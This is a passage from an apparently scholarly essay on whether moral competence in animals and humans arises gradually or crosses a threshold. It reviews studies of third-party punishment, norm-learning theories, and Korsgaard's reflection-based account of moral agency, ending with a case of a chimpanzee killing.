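*Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees* (Rudolf von Rohr, Koski and colleagues, 2012) describes a group at a Swiss zoo after new females had arrived and while two males were competing for the top rank. Those two males intervened in 69 of 438 conflicts (16 per cent), and no other chimpanzee did so. In three other zoo groups, chimpanzees intervened in 0 to 6 per cent of conflicts. Interventions tended to be more common when ranks were unsettled. General capability can hardly explain such differences within a species, just as it can hardly explain why some rats freed a trapped companion and others did not.

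Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues think policing mainly keeps the group stable and may reflect concern for the community. They also considered whether males police to suppress rivals or to persuade new females to stay. Those motives fit the combined data less well, because females also intervened in some groups and the interventions covered every kind of fight. Jensen raised a more modest possibility, that animals intervene because fighting annoys them. An animal that dislikes the commotion and has little to fear from either fighter would behave in much the same way. *Policing in Nonhuman Primates* notes that intervening appears to have few drawbacks for high-ranking animals.

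Policing benefits the group, whatever the motive. In *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates* (2006), Flack, Girvan and colleagues studied 84 captive pigtailed macaques in which a few high-ranking males did most of the policing. On randomly chosen days, they removed three of these males for ten hours. The remaining monkeys groomed and played with fewer partners, even after the researchers accounted for the missing males. Removing a low-ranking female had no such effect.

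### Rats raised as pets

Mikami, Kigami and colleagues (2024), in *Third-party punishment-like behavior in a rat model*, let rats watch through a clear partition as one mouse attacked another. Sixteen of the rats had been raised normally. A caretaker had played with the other 16, which came from the same litters, for 15 minutes almost every day since weaning, as if they were pets. After two minutes of calm, the experimenters removed the partitions.

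The ordinary rats kept away from both mice. The hand-raised rats went to the aggressor more than to the victim and held it down fairly gently with their forepaws, even though the aggressor often fought back. The aggressor attacked less while the rat was there and in the minute after the rat left. The two groups of rats behaved alike with a pair of peaceful mice.

This resembles breaking up a fight more than punishment, since the rats did the aggressor little harm. Hand-raised rats were also less anxious in one of two standard tests, so perhaps all rats dislike a fight and only the bolder ones intervene. Either way, the difference came from upbringing. Mikami and colleagues suggest that third-party punishment may be acquired in affectionate surroundings and not innate, but rats pinning down mice are limited evidence for that conclusion.

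### Infants, children and adults

Eight-month-old babies cannot chase anyone or pull a rope, so Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues let them act by looking (*Third-party punishment by preverbal infants*, 2022). When a baby fixed its gaze on one of two cartoon figures, a stone fell and crushed that figure. After ten rounds, the baby watched one figure hit the other, then had ten more rounds.

The study consisted of five experiments with 24 infants each. The table gives each experiment's Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if watching the attack changed where infants looked than if it did not.

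| Experiment | What happened | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A stone crushed the figure the infant looked at | 2.5 |
| 2 | The object landed softly | 0.27 |
| 3 | The stone followed the infant's gaze only half the time | 0.25 |
| 4 | The figures had no eyes and moved like lifeless objects | 0.60 |
| 5 | Exact repeat of the first experiment | 24.4 |

In the first experiment, infants looked more at the attacker after the attack. The evidence for this was weak at first but became strong with the repeat. The second experiment counts against the idea that infants just found the attacker interesting, and the third counts against the idea that they were only waiting for something bad to happen to it. The fourth was meant to rule out the possibility that infants were reacting to any unpleasant collision, but its factor of 0.60 is close to no evidence either way.

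Infants could produce this result if they disliked the attacker and had learned that looking brings down the stone. That would still be a preference for harming one party to a dispute that doesn't involve them, though it isn't punishment in the biologists' sense, because they give up nothing by looking and the attacker has no chance to reform. Riedl and colleagues found no sign of such a preference in chimpanzees, which are far more capable than an eight-month-old by most measures.

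Kanakogi and colleagues cite studies of older children in which 19-month-olds took treats from a puppet that had behaved badly, and six-year-olds gave up some of their own resources to punish unfairness. The tests differed by age, so the results can't be combined into a single trend, although they seem to show punishment increasing gradually. Children also prefer returning stolen goods to the victim over taking them from the thief.

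In Kenward and Östh's *Enactment of Third-Party Punishment by 4-Year-Olds* (2012), 32 children watched stories in which one child doll attacked another and an adult doll then took away sweets and television from one of them. The children then retold the story and decided what the adult did. When the adult had originally punished the attacker, the children punished or scolded the attacker in 34 per cent of trials and never the victim. When the adult had punished the victim, the children punished or scolded the attacker in 22 per cent of trials and the victim in 14 per cent.

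Four-year-olds are great imitators, yet they corrected the adult more often than they copied the mistake. They may feel that attackers deserve punishment, or they may know from home who usually gets told off. Half the children never punished or scolded anyone.

Adults in experiments punish readily. In *Severity over source*, people could spend up to about seven points to punish a thief. They spent an average of 2.40 points if the thief had robbed them and 2.05 if the thief had robbed someone else. Anger at the thief and pleasure in retaliating could explain this, even if people never thought about deterrence. *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* names pleasure as one likely mechanism.

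### How often people really punish

Laboratory games may overstate how willing people are to punish when doing so leaves them worse off. Players often have no other way to respond to a cheat, whereas in ordinary life people can refuse to help, walk away or demand compensation for the victim. Raihani and Bshary report that people often fail to punish in real settings, and that members of small-scale societies are less willing to punish even in the games, especially on behalf of others. The difference between humans and chimpanzees may therefore be smaller than the best-known experiments suggest.

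Punishers' motives are also less noble than they look. In one game played only once, people who contributed nothing to a common fund punished as much as those who contributed. Raihani and Bshary suspect that many punishers want to get ahead of the target. The games make this easy because a fine usually costs the target more than the punisher. Someone who pays 1 to fine a rival 3 gains 2 on that rival, whether or not the rival behaves better afterwards.

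Researchers disagree about how well punishment works, too. *The emergence of human prosociality* (Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt, 2014) notes that contributions to a common fund fall quickly over repeated rounds but can stay high if players are allowed to punish. Raihani and Bshary reply that punished players may just be matching the contributions of others. In two-player experiments that controlled for this, punishment had no additional effect on cheats, and some studies found that it made them cooperate less or retaliate.

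### When a rule needs enough punishers

Ants and fish enforce cooperation. Chimpanzees rarely enforce it on behalf of others, and people do so more readily than chimpanzees, though perhaps less than experimenters once thought. No level of individual capability separates the species that enforce cooperation from those that don't, but there can still be a threshold in the number of punishers. If breaking a rule gains an offender 3 units and each punisher takes away 1, the offender ends up worse off only when there are at least four punishers.

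| Number of punishers | Offender's net gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 |

An offender breaks even with three punishers and loses only if there are at least four. With two, the offence would still be worth committing, so they would have to punish again and again, losing something each time. Four punishers would seldom have to act, provided that offenders learn from their losses.

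A small change in each member can therefore have a large effect. In a group with ten bystanders, each of whom punishes with probability $p$, an offender expects to lose $10p$. If breaking the rule brings a gain of 3, the offender expects to come out ahead as long as $p$ is below 0.3. Raising $p$ from 0.25 to 0.35 changes the expected net gain from 0.5 to −0.5, although no member has become much more principled or any more intelligent. With 40 bystanders, the threshold is only 0.075. The same calculation applies to monkeys, villagers or AI agents that can fine one another.

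A lack of other punishers can't directly explain why the chimpanzees didn't act, because one chimpanzee could have deprived the thief of everything with a single pull on the rope. But if a lone punisher usually achieves nothing in the wild, chimpanzees may never have acquired the habit the experimenters were looking for.

These sums hold for any rule, good or bad. The gain of 3 might be what a thief takes from a neighbour, or what a shopkeeper earns by serving a family that everyone else shuns. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made the general point in 1992 that punishment can stabilise any behaviour in a group. Andrews and colleagues, who treat punishment as one dimension of norms, mention that brown-headed cowbirds lay their eggs in other species' nests and destroy the whole nest if the hosts reject an egg. A host that submits to this threat raises the cowbird's chick.

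## Learning and upholding social norms

A bird that raises a cowbird's chick to save its nest behaves as though it followed a rule, but it doesn't need any idea of a rule to do so. Philosophers since Ludwig Wittgenstein have distinguished following a rule from behaving in line with one. Observers can't easily tell which an individual is doing, because any run of behaviour fits many rules. A driver who has stopped at every red light this week may be following the rule "stop at red" or the rule "stop at red when the police are about". The driver may also have followed no rule and stopped each time only because the car in front did.

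Mormon crickets, which eat the stragglers in their swarm, show how little a social norm in the broad sense requires. Andrews and colleagues trace the march to basic mechanisms for catching prey and escaping predators. No cricket has to notice that another has stopped marching, and stragglers can't learn from the penalty because it kills them.

Humans can produce norms in much the same way. On a crowded escalator, anyone who stands still gets bumped from behind, so everybody walks, even if each person only wants to get upstairs.

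Monsó and Moore (2023), in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, describe how female fruit flies that watch another female choose a male of a certain colour later prefer males of that colour, a preference that can spread into a local tradition. Unlike the crickets, which face social pressure but don't learn, the flies learn without any known social pressure. Neither requires a large brain, so we can't identify a threshold in moral competence from the mere presence of a norm or tradition. It is more informative to ask how an individual learns and represents a norm, and why it upholds it.

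### Animal candidates and their gaps

The best candidates for social norms in animals are patterns of behavior that an individual could break from. For most of these patterns, researchers know little about how other animals in the group would treat one that did.

In an experiment published in 2013, Erica van de Waal and colleagues trained groups of wild vervet monkeys to prefer either blue or pink corn. Infants adopted their group's preference. Monkeys that moved to a group with the opposite preference switched to its colour, although both colours were available.

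Newcomers that appear to respect local custom have other reasons to copy it. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* (2018) notes that a migrating animal at first knows nothing about where to feed, and may meet unfamiliar foods. *Processing of novel food reveals payoff and rank-biased social learning* (2021) reports that when wild vervets learned to open peanuts, they tended to copy the most successful technique and the techniques of high-ranking monkeys. It found only weak support for a tendency to copy the most common technique.

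The psychologist Heyes (2023), replying to critics in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, says the missing evidence would have to show that residents reward newcomers for eating the local colour or punish them for eating the other, and that newcomers switch for that reason. The residents would not have to intend this effect.

Vervet monkeys come closer to upholding a norm when their groups fight. Andrews and colleagues cite reports that females attack males that stay out of these fights and groom males that take part. The females presumably have a stake in the outcome, so they may only be reacting to males that let them down, but their behavior still penalizes staying out and rewards taking part. Dog play is similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, larger dogs hold back with smaller ones, and dogs tend to exclude those that play too aggressively. Fear of getting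 hurt would be enough to explain the exclusion.

Chimpanzees let infants do things that they would not tolerate from juveniles or adults, which might reflect a norm against harming infants. In 2015, Claudia Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues showed captive chimpanzees videos of unfamiliar chimpanzees killing an infant. The captive chimpanzees watched these longer than videos of fights between adults or of a group hunting monkeys, but only one showed signs of distress or anger, by displaying at the screen. Gonzalez-Cabrera (2022), in *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, considers curiosity a better explanation than disapproval, and Monsó and Moore suspect that chimpanzees may not care much about such acts. Chimpanzees may also care less about strangers on a screen than about their own group. Field researchers have reported chimpanzees protesting and intervening when others attacked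 infants in their group.

Female chimpanzees at one zoo have a local custom called the cross-arm walk, which makes walking less efficient. When two new females joined the group, one took up the walk soon after arriving and the other did not. Some time later, the first appeared better integrated. A comparison of two animals can't show whether the others accepted her because she walked as they did or because she was more sociable, which would probably have led her both to copy more and to make friends faster.

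### Six dimensions of norms

Andrews and colleagues describe norms along six dimensions, each with numbered levels. Four concern the individual mind: how it represents rules, how it understands others' behaviour, whether it acts alone or as part of a "we", and what motivates it. The other two, punishment and teaching, concern how a community maintains a norm.

Rule-following has five levels:

1. **Emergent regularities.** The pattern arises from shared biology with very little mental representation, as in the cricket swarm.
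2. **Implicit representations.** The animal learns through reward and penalty which actions turn out well. A young monkey that has received a few bites may leave a dominant monkey's food alone without representing any rule about rank.
3. **Non-propositional representations.** A mental map or a plan of movement sets a standard, and a feeling signals when an action departs from it. A pianist who winces at a wrong note may be relying on this.
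4. **Propositional representations.** The mind builds rules out of parts that it can recombine, somewhat as a sentence combines words. Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth have argued that baboons represent their dominance hierarchy in such a way, but it is controversial whether any non-human animal can do this.
5. **Public language.** People state rules, discuss them and argue about when they apply.

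Understanding behaviour begins with simple association and progresses to recognising goals and knowledge, then to attributing beliefs, and finally to attributing beliefs about beliefs. At the lowest level of collective agency, individuals pursue only their own aims. At higher levels, they coordinate for their own benefit, pursue a joint goal, and finally identify with a group. Motivation runs from immediate self-interest through reciprocity and reputation to following a norm for its own sake. The levels of motivation don't rise with intelligence, because keeping count of favours may be harder than liking to conform.

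Andrews and colleagues sketch hypothetical profiles for crickets, chimpanzees and three-year-old children. The table gives approximate levels based on their descriptions and the evidence on each group.

| Dimension (number of levels) | Mormon crickets | Chimpanzees | Three-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-following (5) | 1 | 2, perhaps 3 | 5, in a simple form |
| Understanding behaviour (4) | 1 at most | 2, perhaps 3 | 2, with 3 still fragile |
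| Collective agency (4) | 1 | 2, perhaps 3 | 3 |
| Motivation (4) | 1 | 2, perhaps 4 towards infants | Mixed, perhaps up to 4 |
| Punishment (3) | Unclear, though stragglers die | 1, with 2 in dispute | 2, in the form of protest |
| Teaching (4) | None | 1, with anecdotes of 3 | 3, in the form of correction |

Three-year-olds are well ahead of chimpanzees in language, but not clearly ahead in understanding beliefs. Most developmental psychologists think children acquire that ability at about four and a half, and some experiments suggest apes have a form of it. A single score for "normative ability" would hide this difference.

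The framework's numbering makes its levels look like steps, but it isn't evidence that the abilities arrive that way. Better evidence for a threshold would be several dimensions rising sharply together, in the same species or at the same age. Andrews and colleagues expect to find clusters, but leave the search for them to future research.

Gonzalez-Cabrera instead uses continuous scales for how widely a norm applies, how far people follow it for its own sake, and how strongly they correct departures from it. We could measure the second by checking how much compliance depends on reward. Suppose one person joins the back of the queue 95 per cent of the time when watched and 90 per cent when unwatched, while another person's rate falls from 95 to 20 per cent. Only the first person largely follows the norm for its own sake. Gonzalez-Cabrera doubts that great apes represent social norms in this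 sense, but allows that if they do, they may differ from humans only in degree.

### Rival accounts of what humans added

In 2006, Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed that humans inherit a mental system specialised for norms. One part of it detects signs of a norm in the surrounding culture and works out what the norm requires. Another stores the norm, detects violations, and motivates people to comply and to punish violators. A child could then learn any society's rules about food or marriage without inheriting the rules themselves. Supporters usually hold that only humans have such a system, which implies a threshold between us and the other apes. Still, the system could have evolved piece by piece, and Simon Fitzpatrick has argued that other great apes might share it.

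Supporters of an inherited norm system point out that norms exist in all human cultures, develop early, and motivate people even when they have nothing to gain. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) replies that none of this requires such a system. Societies with similar problems may have found similar solutions, and an ability such as reading can be important without having its own inherited mechanism. People also confuse what is common with what is right, which is odd if they have a system dedicated to norms. In one experiment, children aged 4 to 13 were told that a group commonly listened to a certain kind of music. They disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and explained their disapproval in terms of what was allowed.

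Michael Tomasello proposes that human morality evolved in two steps. First, early humans became able to pursue a goal jointly, as a "we", and partners came to feel that they owed it to each other to do their part. Later, the "we" expanded to the whole group, and people began to think in terms of how "we" do things here. This implies two thresholds, both in the ability to share goals and perspectives. The first may be less sharp than the proposal suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that chimpanzees, bonobos and dogs sometimes try to re-engage a partner when something interrupts a joint activity, and researchers treat this as a sign of a shared goal. It is less clear that any nonhuman animal thinks of its whole group as a "we".

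Heyes gives general learning a larger role. On this account, young children learn to share toys in the same way they learn to reach for them, because both bring rewards. They react badly to unusual behaviour partly because surprises are unpleasant. Many animals have these processes too. Explicit thought about what people may or must do comes later. Children build it from general reasoning and their understanding of other minds, with help from what Heyes calls commentary, or statements about what people ought to do. Each generation would then have to learn from the last how to think about rules, much as it learns to read.

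This account predicts that moral competence rises gradually within a lifetime. Heyes cites a study of people aged 5 to 86 in which scores on tests of moral reasoning rose linearly with years of formal education. The schooling may not have caused the rise, since people who do well on such tests may also stay in education longer. Across species, however, the account implies a threshold, because commentary requires language. A species with bigger brains would still need a language, and a community that uses it to discuss conduct, to cross that threshold.

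Jonathan Birch traces normative thought to skilled toolmaking. A person shaping a stone axe compares it with a mental model of how it should turn out, and our ancestors may have begun to apply the same sense of correct and incorrect to social behaviour. The skill presumably improved gradually, but it could have extended to social life slowly or abruptly. Birch thinks this kind of skill evolved only in the human lineage. His critics reply that chimpanzees choose different sticks and probes to fish for termites, which suggests they too have standards for a good tool.

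Pain, one of Heyes's commentators, uses stone tools to estimate that explicit thinking about norms first emerged between 1.7 million and 300,000 years ago. Heyes notes that such estimates depend on big assumptions about the thinking that toolmaking requires, but encourages more cognitive scientists to do this kind of work. Even if the dates are right, they span 1.4 million years, so the change could have been sudden or slow.

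*Naïve Normativity* (Andrews, 2020) gives the least demanding account, which requires four abilities: recognising agents, distinguishing one's own group from others, learning the group's traditions socially, and responding to behaviour as appropriate or inappropriate. People often follow norms without anything more sophisticated. When the anthropologist Joseph Henrich asked a Mapuche man why he mixed wood ash into corn, the man said it was the custom. He didn't know that the ash releases niacin, which prevents pellagra, a fatal disease, yet a child who left it out would be corrected. Andrews argues that great apes may have all four abilities. If they do, humans built on older abilities, and competence with norms probably arose gradually.

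In *Social interdependencies*, van Schaik, Brügger and Burkart (2026) trace the origin of social norms further back, to parental care. Parents feel driven to feed their young, and the young expect food and throw tantrums when weaning begins. Evolution then extended these motives and expectations to mates, friends and allies, and humans extended them to the whole group and put them into words. On this account, moral competence would have risen gradually over a very long period. But an infant that throws a tantrum over lost milk may care only about its own loss, whereas people also apply norms when they lose nothing themselves.

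### Children who correct a puppet

Some of the most discussed evidence on these accounts comes from young children, who object when someone does a thing the "wrong" way. In a typical experiment, a child watches an adult do something with an object and then sees a puppet do it differently. Children often put the object where the adult had put it, or say things like "No, it does not go like this!" Such protest begins at 18 months in some studies and at about three years in others. The difference may partly reflect speech, since toddlers can move an object before they can say where it must go.

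The children may have seen the adult's action only once, with no sign that anyone else does the same or approves of it. An inherited norm system that detected norms too readily could produce their protest. On Tomasello's account, the children may be defending the way "we" do it. Birch could say that the puppet's action doesn't match the children's model of the correct action, and Andrews could say that the children respond to the puppet's action as inappropriate.

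Heyes offers a simpler explanation of the protest. The children have just seen the adult's action, so the puppet's different one is an unpleasant surprise. Adults have also rewarded them for copying in the past. The children may also have discovered that saying "no" and "must" is an effective way to change what others do. The protest therefore fits the accounts of Sripada and Stich, Tomasello, Birch, Andrews and Heyes.

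New experiments could test Heyes's explanation against the others. Researchers could make the two actions equally familiar, or reward children beforehand for doing the opposite of what the adult does. The protest should weaken in the first case if general learning drives it, and reverse in the second, so that children object when the puppet copies the adult. If the children are applying a rule, neither change should matter much. Heyes accepts that many existing studies control for familiarity, but says they rarely test one theory's prediction against another's.

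Brain recordings have not settled the question either. In one study, preschool children who protested when an adult tore a page out of a library book also differed from the other children in an early brain response to pictures of harm, a response linked to perception and attention. Heyes regards this as consistent with general learning. But Sripada and Stich's norm system would also work largely automatically, so the result hardly favours one account over the other.

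The protest does count against the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's more demanding theory. She holds that people follow a social norm because they believe that others follow it and that others believe everyone should. Three-year-olds are poor at attributing beliefs, yet they already try to make others conform.

### Whether claims about animal norms are testable

Some sceptics think the case for norms in animals is not yet a proper theory. Sánchez (2024), in *Theory-Construction in Comparative Cognition*, contrasts it with research on causal understanding in which crows drop stones into a tube of water to bring floating food within reach. Psychologists can give this test to other species and vary it to rule out other explanations. Sánchez argues that supporters of animal norms have no comparable test, and that the behaviours they cite may be purely self-interested.

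Sánchez also objects that Andrews combines evidence from different ape behaviours. Andrews uses border patrols as evidence that chimpanzees learn traditions, and their reactions to unequal rewards as evidence that they punish, but Sánchez argues that a real norm would have to show all the required abilities in a single behaviour. The behaviours may also have evolved at different times and for different purposes, so we may learn no more about their causes by calling them all "normative" than we learn about bees and taxi drivers by saying that both navigate. The argument that norms might not require language or an understanding of beliefs concerns what animals could have, and doesn't predict what they will do in an experiment.

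Jensen and colleagues offer a simpler explanation of primate "rules". A subordinate that leaves a dominant's food alone may have learned to fear retaliation. It doesn't need to think that the rule binds anyone or applies to others in the same position.

These objections are stronger against claims about animals' thoughts than against claims about their societies. Researchers can test whether vervets treat a monkey worse after it eats the wrong colour of corn, and if they don't, that counts against a norm. It is much harder to test whether the vervets think the monkey ought to have chosen differently. Andrews treats thoughts about what ought to happen as one way of considering situations that are not actual. If that is right, animals that have such thoughts should also do well in tests of planning and of reasoning about what might have happened, a prediction Sánchez finds promising. Sánchez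 also accepts that a lack of evidence for animal norms doesn't prove their absence.

### What language adds

Language is the strongest candidate for a threshold, because apparently only humans can state a rule. People can explain a rule before anyone breaks it, agree on exceptions or argue that it is unjust, none of which is possible for a monkey that learns from bites and grooming.

But language alone may not be enough. Monsó and Moore contrast "I do not like your behaviour" with "Your behaviour is inappropriate". Someone who says the first only reports a feeling, while someone who says the second appeals to a standard that doesn't depend on the speaker. They argue that Heyes has not explained where talk of such standards came from. If people had the idea before they had words for it, the important change came before language.

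Monsó and Moore also pose a dilemma about which animals have social norms. Many simple species may qualify if complying with norms and enforcing them is enough, but requiring commentary on norms would exclude animals by definition. Heyes replies that compliance and enforcement are enough for implicit norms, while explicit norms also require language.

A mixed answer is therefore reasonable. Stating and debating rules has a threshold because it requires language, but enforcing a pattern of behaviour can be done without it. This threshold is not a level of general capability, since three-year-olds can talk about rules before they can reliably attribute beliefs to others, which apes may be able to do. The ability keeps growing above the threshold. Six-year-olds, for example, usually can't extract the moral of a story unless they explain the story to an adult.

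The ability to discuss norms may also change behaviour less than one would expect. Heyes points to evidence from Western samples that people often act first and find a rule to justify their action afterwards. In economic games, people who have experienced institutions that effectively punish selfishness give more to others, but are no more likely to punish those who give too little. If they had come to believe that giving is right, they would probably have punished more as well. They seem instead to have formed a habit of giving, which they could have learned without language.

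## Whether moral agency requires a minimum of reflection

For Korsgaard, morality begins with the ability to ask whether an action is right. In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality* (2010), she calls this ability "normative self-government" and defines it as the capacity to do something because one thinks one ought to. A person who gives to others out of habit may have this ability without ever having asked whether giving is right. In her view, a chimpanzee and a person might both comfort a friend out of sympathy, but only the person could also do it out of duty.

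Her argument, which she also made in a 2006 commentary on de Waal's work, runs as follows:

1. To act for a moral reason, one must be able to step back from a motive and ask whether to act on it.
2. This ability is all or nothing.
3. Only humans have it.
4. Therefore only humans are moral, and morality began with this ability.

If the argument works, morality has a threshold even if helping, fairness and punishment all develop gradually.

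### Stepping back from a motive

In *Fellow Creatures* (2004), Korsgaard explains what stepping back involves. A cat sees a mouse as something to chase. A puppy that has met a porcupine learns to see porcupines as something to avoid. Korsgaard calls this kind of learning intelligence and distinguishes it from rationality. The puppy is aware of the porcupine as frightening, but a rational being is also aware that she is afraid and that her fear inclines her to run, so she can ask whether she should run.

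In *The Activity of Reason* (2009), Korsgaard calls this gap between motive and action "reflective distance" and argues that it makes a choice unavoidable. Someone who notices that anger is pushing her to hit a colleague has to accept or reject the anger as a reason for hitting him. As a Kantian, Korsgaard thinks the test is whether the angry person could want everyone to act on the same principle.

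On this account, an animal could become much better at learning without getting any closer to morality. The threshold would be a form of self-awareness, and general capability would matter only if it led to that self-awareness.

### All or nothing, and only in humans?

Korsgaard believes that only humans are rational in this sense, but she accepts that the question is empirical and that some other species might qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that monkeys and dolphins monitor how uncertain they are. This monitoring is awareness of one's own state of mind, but it falls well short of judging a motive.

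The claim that the ability is all or nothing is harder to defend. In her 2009 paper, Korsgaard herself suggests that animal minds range along a scale. Simple animals respond almost mechanically, others use categories such as "food" or "threat", and the most sophisticated may be aware that they find certain things desirable or fearful. An animal with that awareness would already have part of what she requires of a rational being, but it would still have to notice that its desire is inclining it to act. That seems a small step to account for the whole difference between moral and non-moral creatures.

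Korsgaard could reply that the size of the step doesn't matter, because a creature either has asked "should I?" or it hasn't. That is fair, but creatures that can ask the question may differ in how often they ask it, how many of their motives they ask it about, and how much asking it affects what they do. The ability could have a definite beginning and still grow gradually from almost nothing.

Nelson, in *Kantian Animal Moral Psychology*, objects that the Kantian argument against animal morality uses "rational" in two senses. When Kantians say that morality requires rationality, they mean the freedom that people have to assume they have when they decide what to do. Observation can't establish that freedom, even in other people, because an observer explains behaviour by its causes. When Kantians say that animals are not rational, they mean that animals lack a psychological ability, which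 observation can investigate. But lacking that ability doesn't prove that animals lack the freedom. Nelson concludes that Kantians should treat animal morality as an open question. They also can't prove that other people are moral, and have to take it as a practical assumption.

### Whether scrutiny brings control

The usual argument that acting for a moral reason requires reflection is based on control. On this view, a creature that can't examine its motives can't resist them, so it makes no sense to say that it should resist them, and its motives can't give it moral reasons.

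The philosopher Mark Rowlands denies that examining a motive gives a person control over it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his reply, the problem of control arises again for the person's thoughts about their motives. Suppose a man wants to hit someone and thinks, "I shouldn't." That thought may or may not stop him. If he can control whether it does only by examining the thought too, he needs a further thought, and then another. If he can control this without examining the thought, then control doesn't depend on examination, and perhaps he could have controlled the urge directly.

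Korsgaard distinguishes two ways of resisting an impulse. A dog may leave a steak alone because its fear of its owner is stronger than its hunger, while a person can leave it alone because she judges that taking it would be wrong. The distinction asserts that judgment can control an impulse but doesn't explain how, and people often do things they judge to be wrong.

Rowlands's reply removes one reason for requiring reflection, but it doesn't show that reflection is useless. *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?* (Simoneau-Gilbert, 2025) describes research in which adults told children not to look at or play with a toy. The children who resisted often told themselves not to touch it. If such reminders help, a creature that can't reflect may have less control over its motives than one that can, but it may still have some.

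### Moral reasons without responsibility

Rowlands uses the term "moral subject" for a being that sometimes acts for moral reasons but isn't responsible for what it does. Such a being needs emotions that reliably respond to what is good or bad in a situation, but it doesn't need the concepts "good" and "bad". Rowlands compares this to his dog Hugo chasing a squirrel up a tree. Hugo may not have our concept of a squirrel, but he can believe that the chaseable thing is up there, and the squirrel's presence makes his belief true. In the same way, an animal that is upset by a companion's suffering and tries to end it may be responding to something bad without thinking of it as bad.

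A moral subject would have at least a minimal form of moral competence, since it behaves well in response to a morally relevant feature of the situation. Rowlands does not count it as a moral agent, because he thinks responsibility requires understanding why an act is right or wrong. He applies the distinction to people too, including the two ten-year-old boys who murdered the toddler James Bulger in Merseyside in 1993 and admitted planning to kill a child. He thinks their motives were evil even if they were too young to be full moral agents.

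An animal may respond reliably to suffering without acting for a moral reason. A rat that frees a trapped companion may only want to end its own discomfort, and that discomfort would track the companion's suffering as well as real concern would. Rowlands needs to say whether such a rat is a moral subject under his theory.

Korsgaard also reasonably points out that nobody would blame an animal for being unprincipled or thoughtless. Some moral qualities clearly require reflection, but it doesn't follow that kindness does.

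### Children and impulsive adults

If the standard of reflection is high enough to exclude other animals, it may exclude many people as well. Simoneau-Gilbert reviews research on when children begin to meet it. Four-year-olds can choose between options in a moral dilemma and justify their choice by their own wishes or someone else's needs, but children don't reliably weigh a wider range of moral principles until about nine. Between three and nine, they also tend to treat hurting a member of another group as more like breaking a convention than a moral rule. They don't yet apply moral rules to everyone, as Kant's test requires, so by that standard a five-year-old who looks after unhappy classmates isn't acting morally.

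Korsgaard regards infants as rational beings whose reason is undeveloped. This may protect their standing, but it doesn't settle when a child's actions start to be moral. She could deny that any children are moral agents, but Simoneau-Gilbert replies that older children already have a stable view of themselves, choose between principles and act on their choice. Korsgaard could instead accept that reflection develops by degrees and that moral agency begins at a certain level of it. Simoneau-Gilbert grants that this would not defeat Korsgaard's theory. But someone would then have to decide which level counts, and the threshold would no longer follow from the nature of reflection alone.

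Impulsive adults are a weaker counterexample to Korsgaard's argument, which requires only the ability to reflect. People praise a passer-by who jumps into a river to save a child without thinking, and blame a man who hits someone in a rage, but both adults presumably have that ability even if they don't use it. People with impaired self-control are harder for her to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most people still hold drug addicts responsible to some extent.

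### Agency by degrees

Simoneau-Gilbert concludes that moral agency comes in degrees and consists of two groups of abilities, those for recognising what matters morally and those for controlling one's behaviour accordingly. Both groups include emotional as well as intellectual abilities, and both develop over time.

On her account, an animal that catches another's distress has access to the fact that suffering is bad. If it can also tell that someone caused the suffering on purpose, it has access to what makes that act wrong. Animals that form relationships come to expect decent treatment from one another and get angry when they don't receive it. If they can adjust to each other's anger, they are already holding one another responsible in a simple way.

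Simoneau-Gilbert therefore uses "moral agency" more loosely than most philosophers, for whom it includes responsibility. On her view, a newborn that cries because another baby is crying would have the lowest degree of moral agency but no responsibility. She also suggests that self-driving cars and robots are a reason to separate moral agency from responsibility.

Rowlands considers it absurd to hold animals even partly responsible. If a pig that steals a farmer's turnips is less responsible than a person, he asks, should a court have it flogged instead of executed? Simoneau-Gilbert answers that he confuses moral with legal responsibility, and that being less responsible can mean being responsible for fewer acts, not only being punished more lightly for the same ones. In an example she borrows from the philosopher Paul Shapiro, a four-year-old may be responsible for hitting his sister but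 not for loudly pointing out a disabled person in the street, because he can't be expected to know that this might hurt the person. Similarly, a pig may not know that taking turnips is wrong.

Her case against thresholds is less convincing than her case for degrees of responsibility. It may be hard to say when a child becomes a moral agent, but the difference between agents and non-agents can be real without a sharp boundary, as the difference between bald men and other men is. Having one component of agency also doesn't make a being an agent to a low degree. If agency requires several abilities to work together, it could appear late even though each of them grows smoothly.

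### A killing among chimpanzees

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares views of moral agency using a case that the writer Carl Safina described in 2020. Duane, a former alpha male in a wild chimpanzee community, had taken to leading females away from the group for sex. When he tried this with a female called Lola, she offered to mate on the spot, but he wanted her to come with him. After repeatedly failing to make her follow, he beat her and threw her from a tree, and she died of her injuries. Safina interprets the killing as murderous rage caused by frustration, since it otherwise makes no sense for a male to kill a fertile female.

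The table applies the three theories to Duane, on the assumption that chimpanzees can respond to others' suffering but can't reflect on their motives.

| Theory | Was his motive morally bad? | Was he a moral agent? | Could he deserve blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korsgaard | No | No | No |
| Rowlands | Yes | No | No |
| Simoneau-Gilbert | Yes | To some degree | Perhaps, from other chimpanzees |

For Korsgaard, Lola's death was terrible, but Duane did nothing morally wrong, because he could not have asked himself whether to act on his rage. Rowlands can say that Duane's motive was bad and that he made the world worse, while denying that he deserves blame. On Simoneau-Gilbert's theory, Duane's responsibility depends on whether he registered Lola's pain, knew that he was causing it, and had enough control to stop.

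Chimpanzees can hold back impulses and foresee many effects of what they do, so it would be hasty to assume that Duane had no agency at all. A man who killed in a similar rage would get little sympathy for saying that his emotions had overcome him. Korsgaard can explain why we judge the man differently by saying that he could have stepped back from his impulse. Critics of her standard may doubt that he could have done so at that moment any more than Duane could.

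Even if Duane, a chimpanzee, deserves blame, it doesn't follow that people should punish him. We can judge that a foreign government mistreats its citizens without having the right to intervene. Duane also would not understand what the punishment was for.

### Drawing a line on a continuous scale

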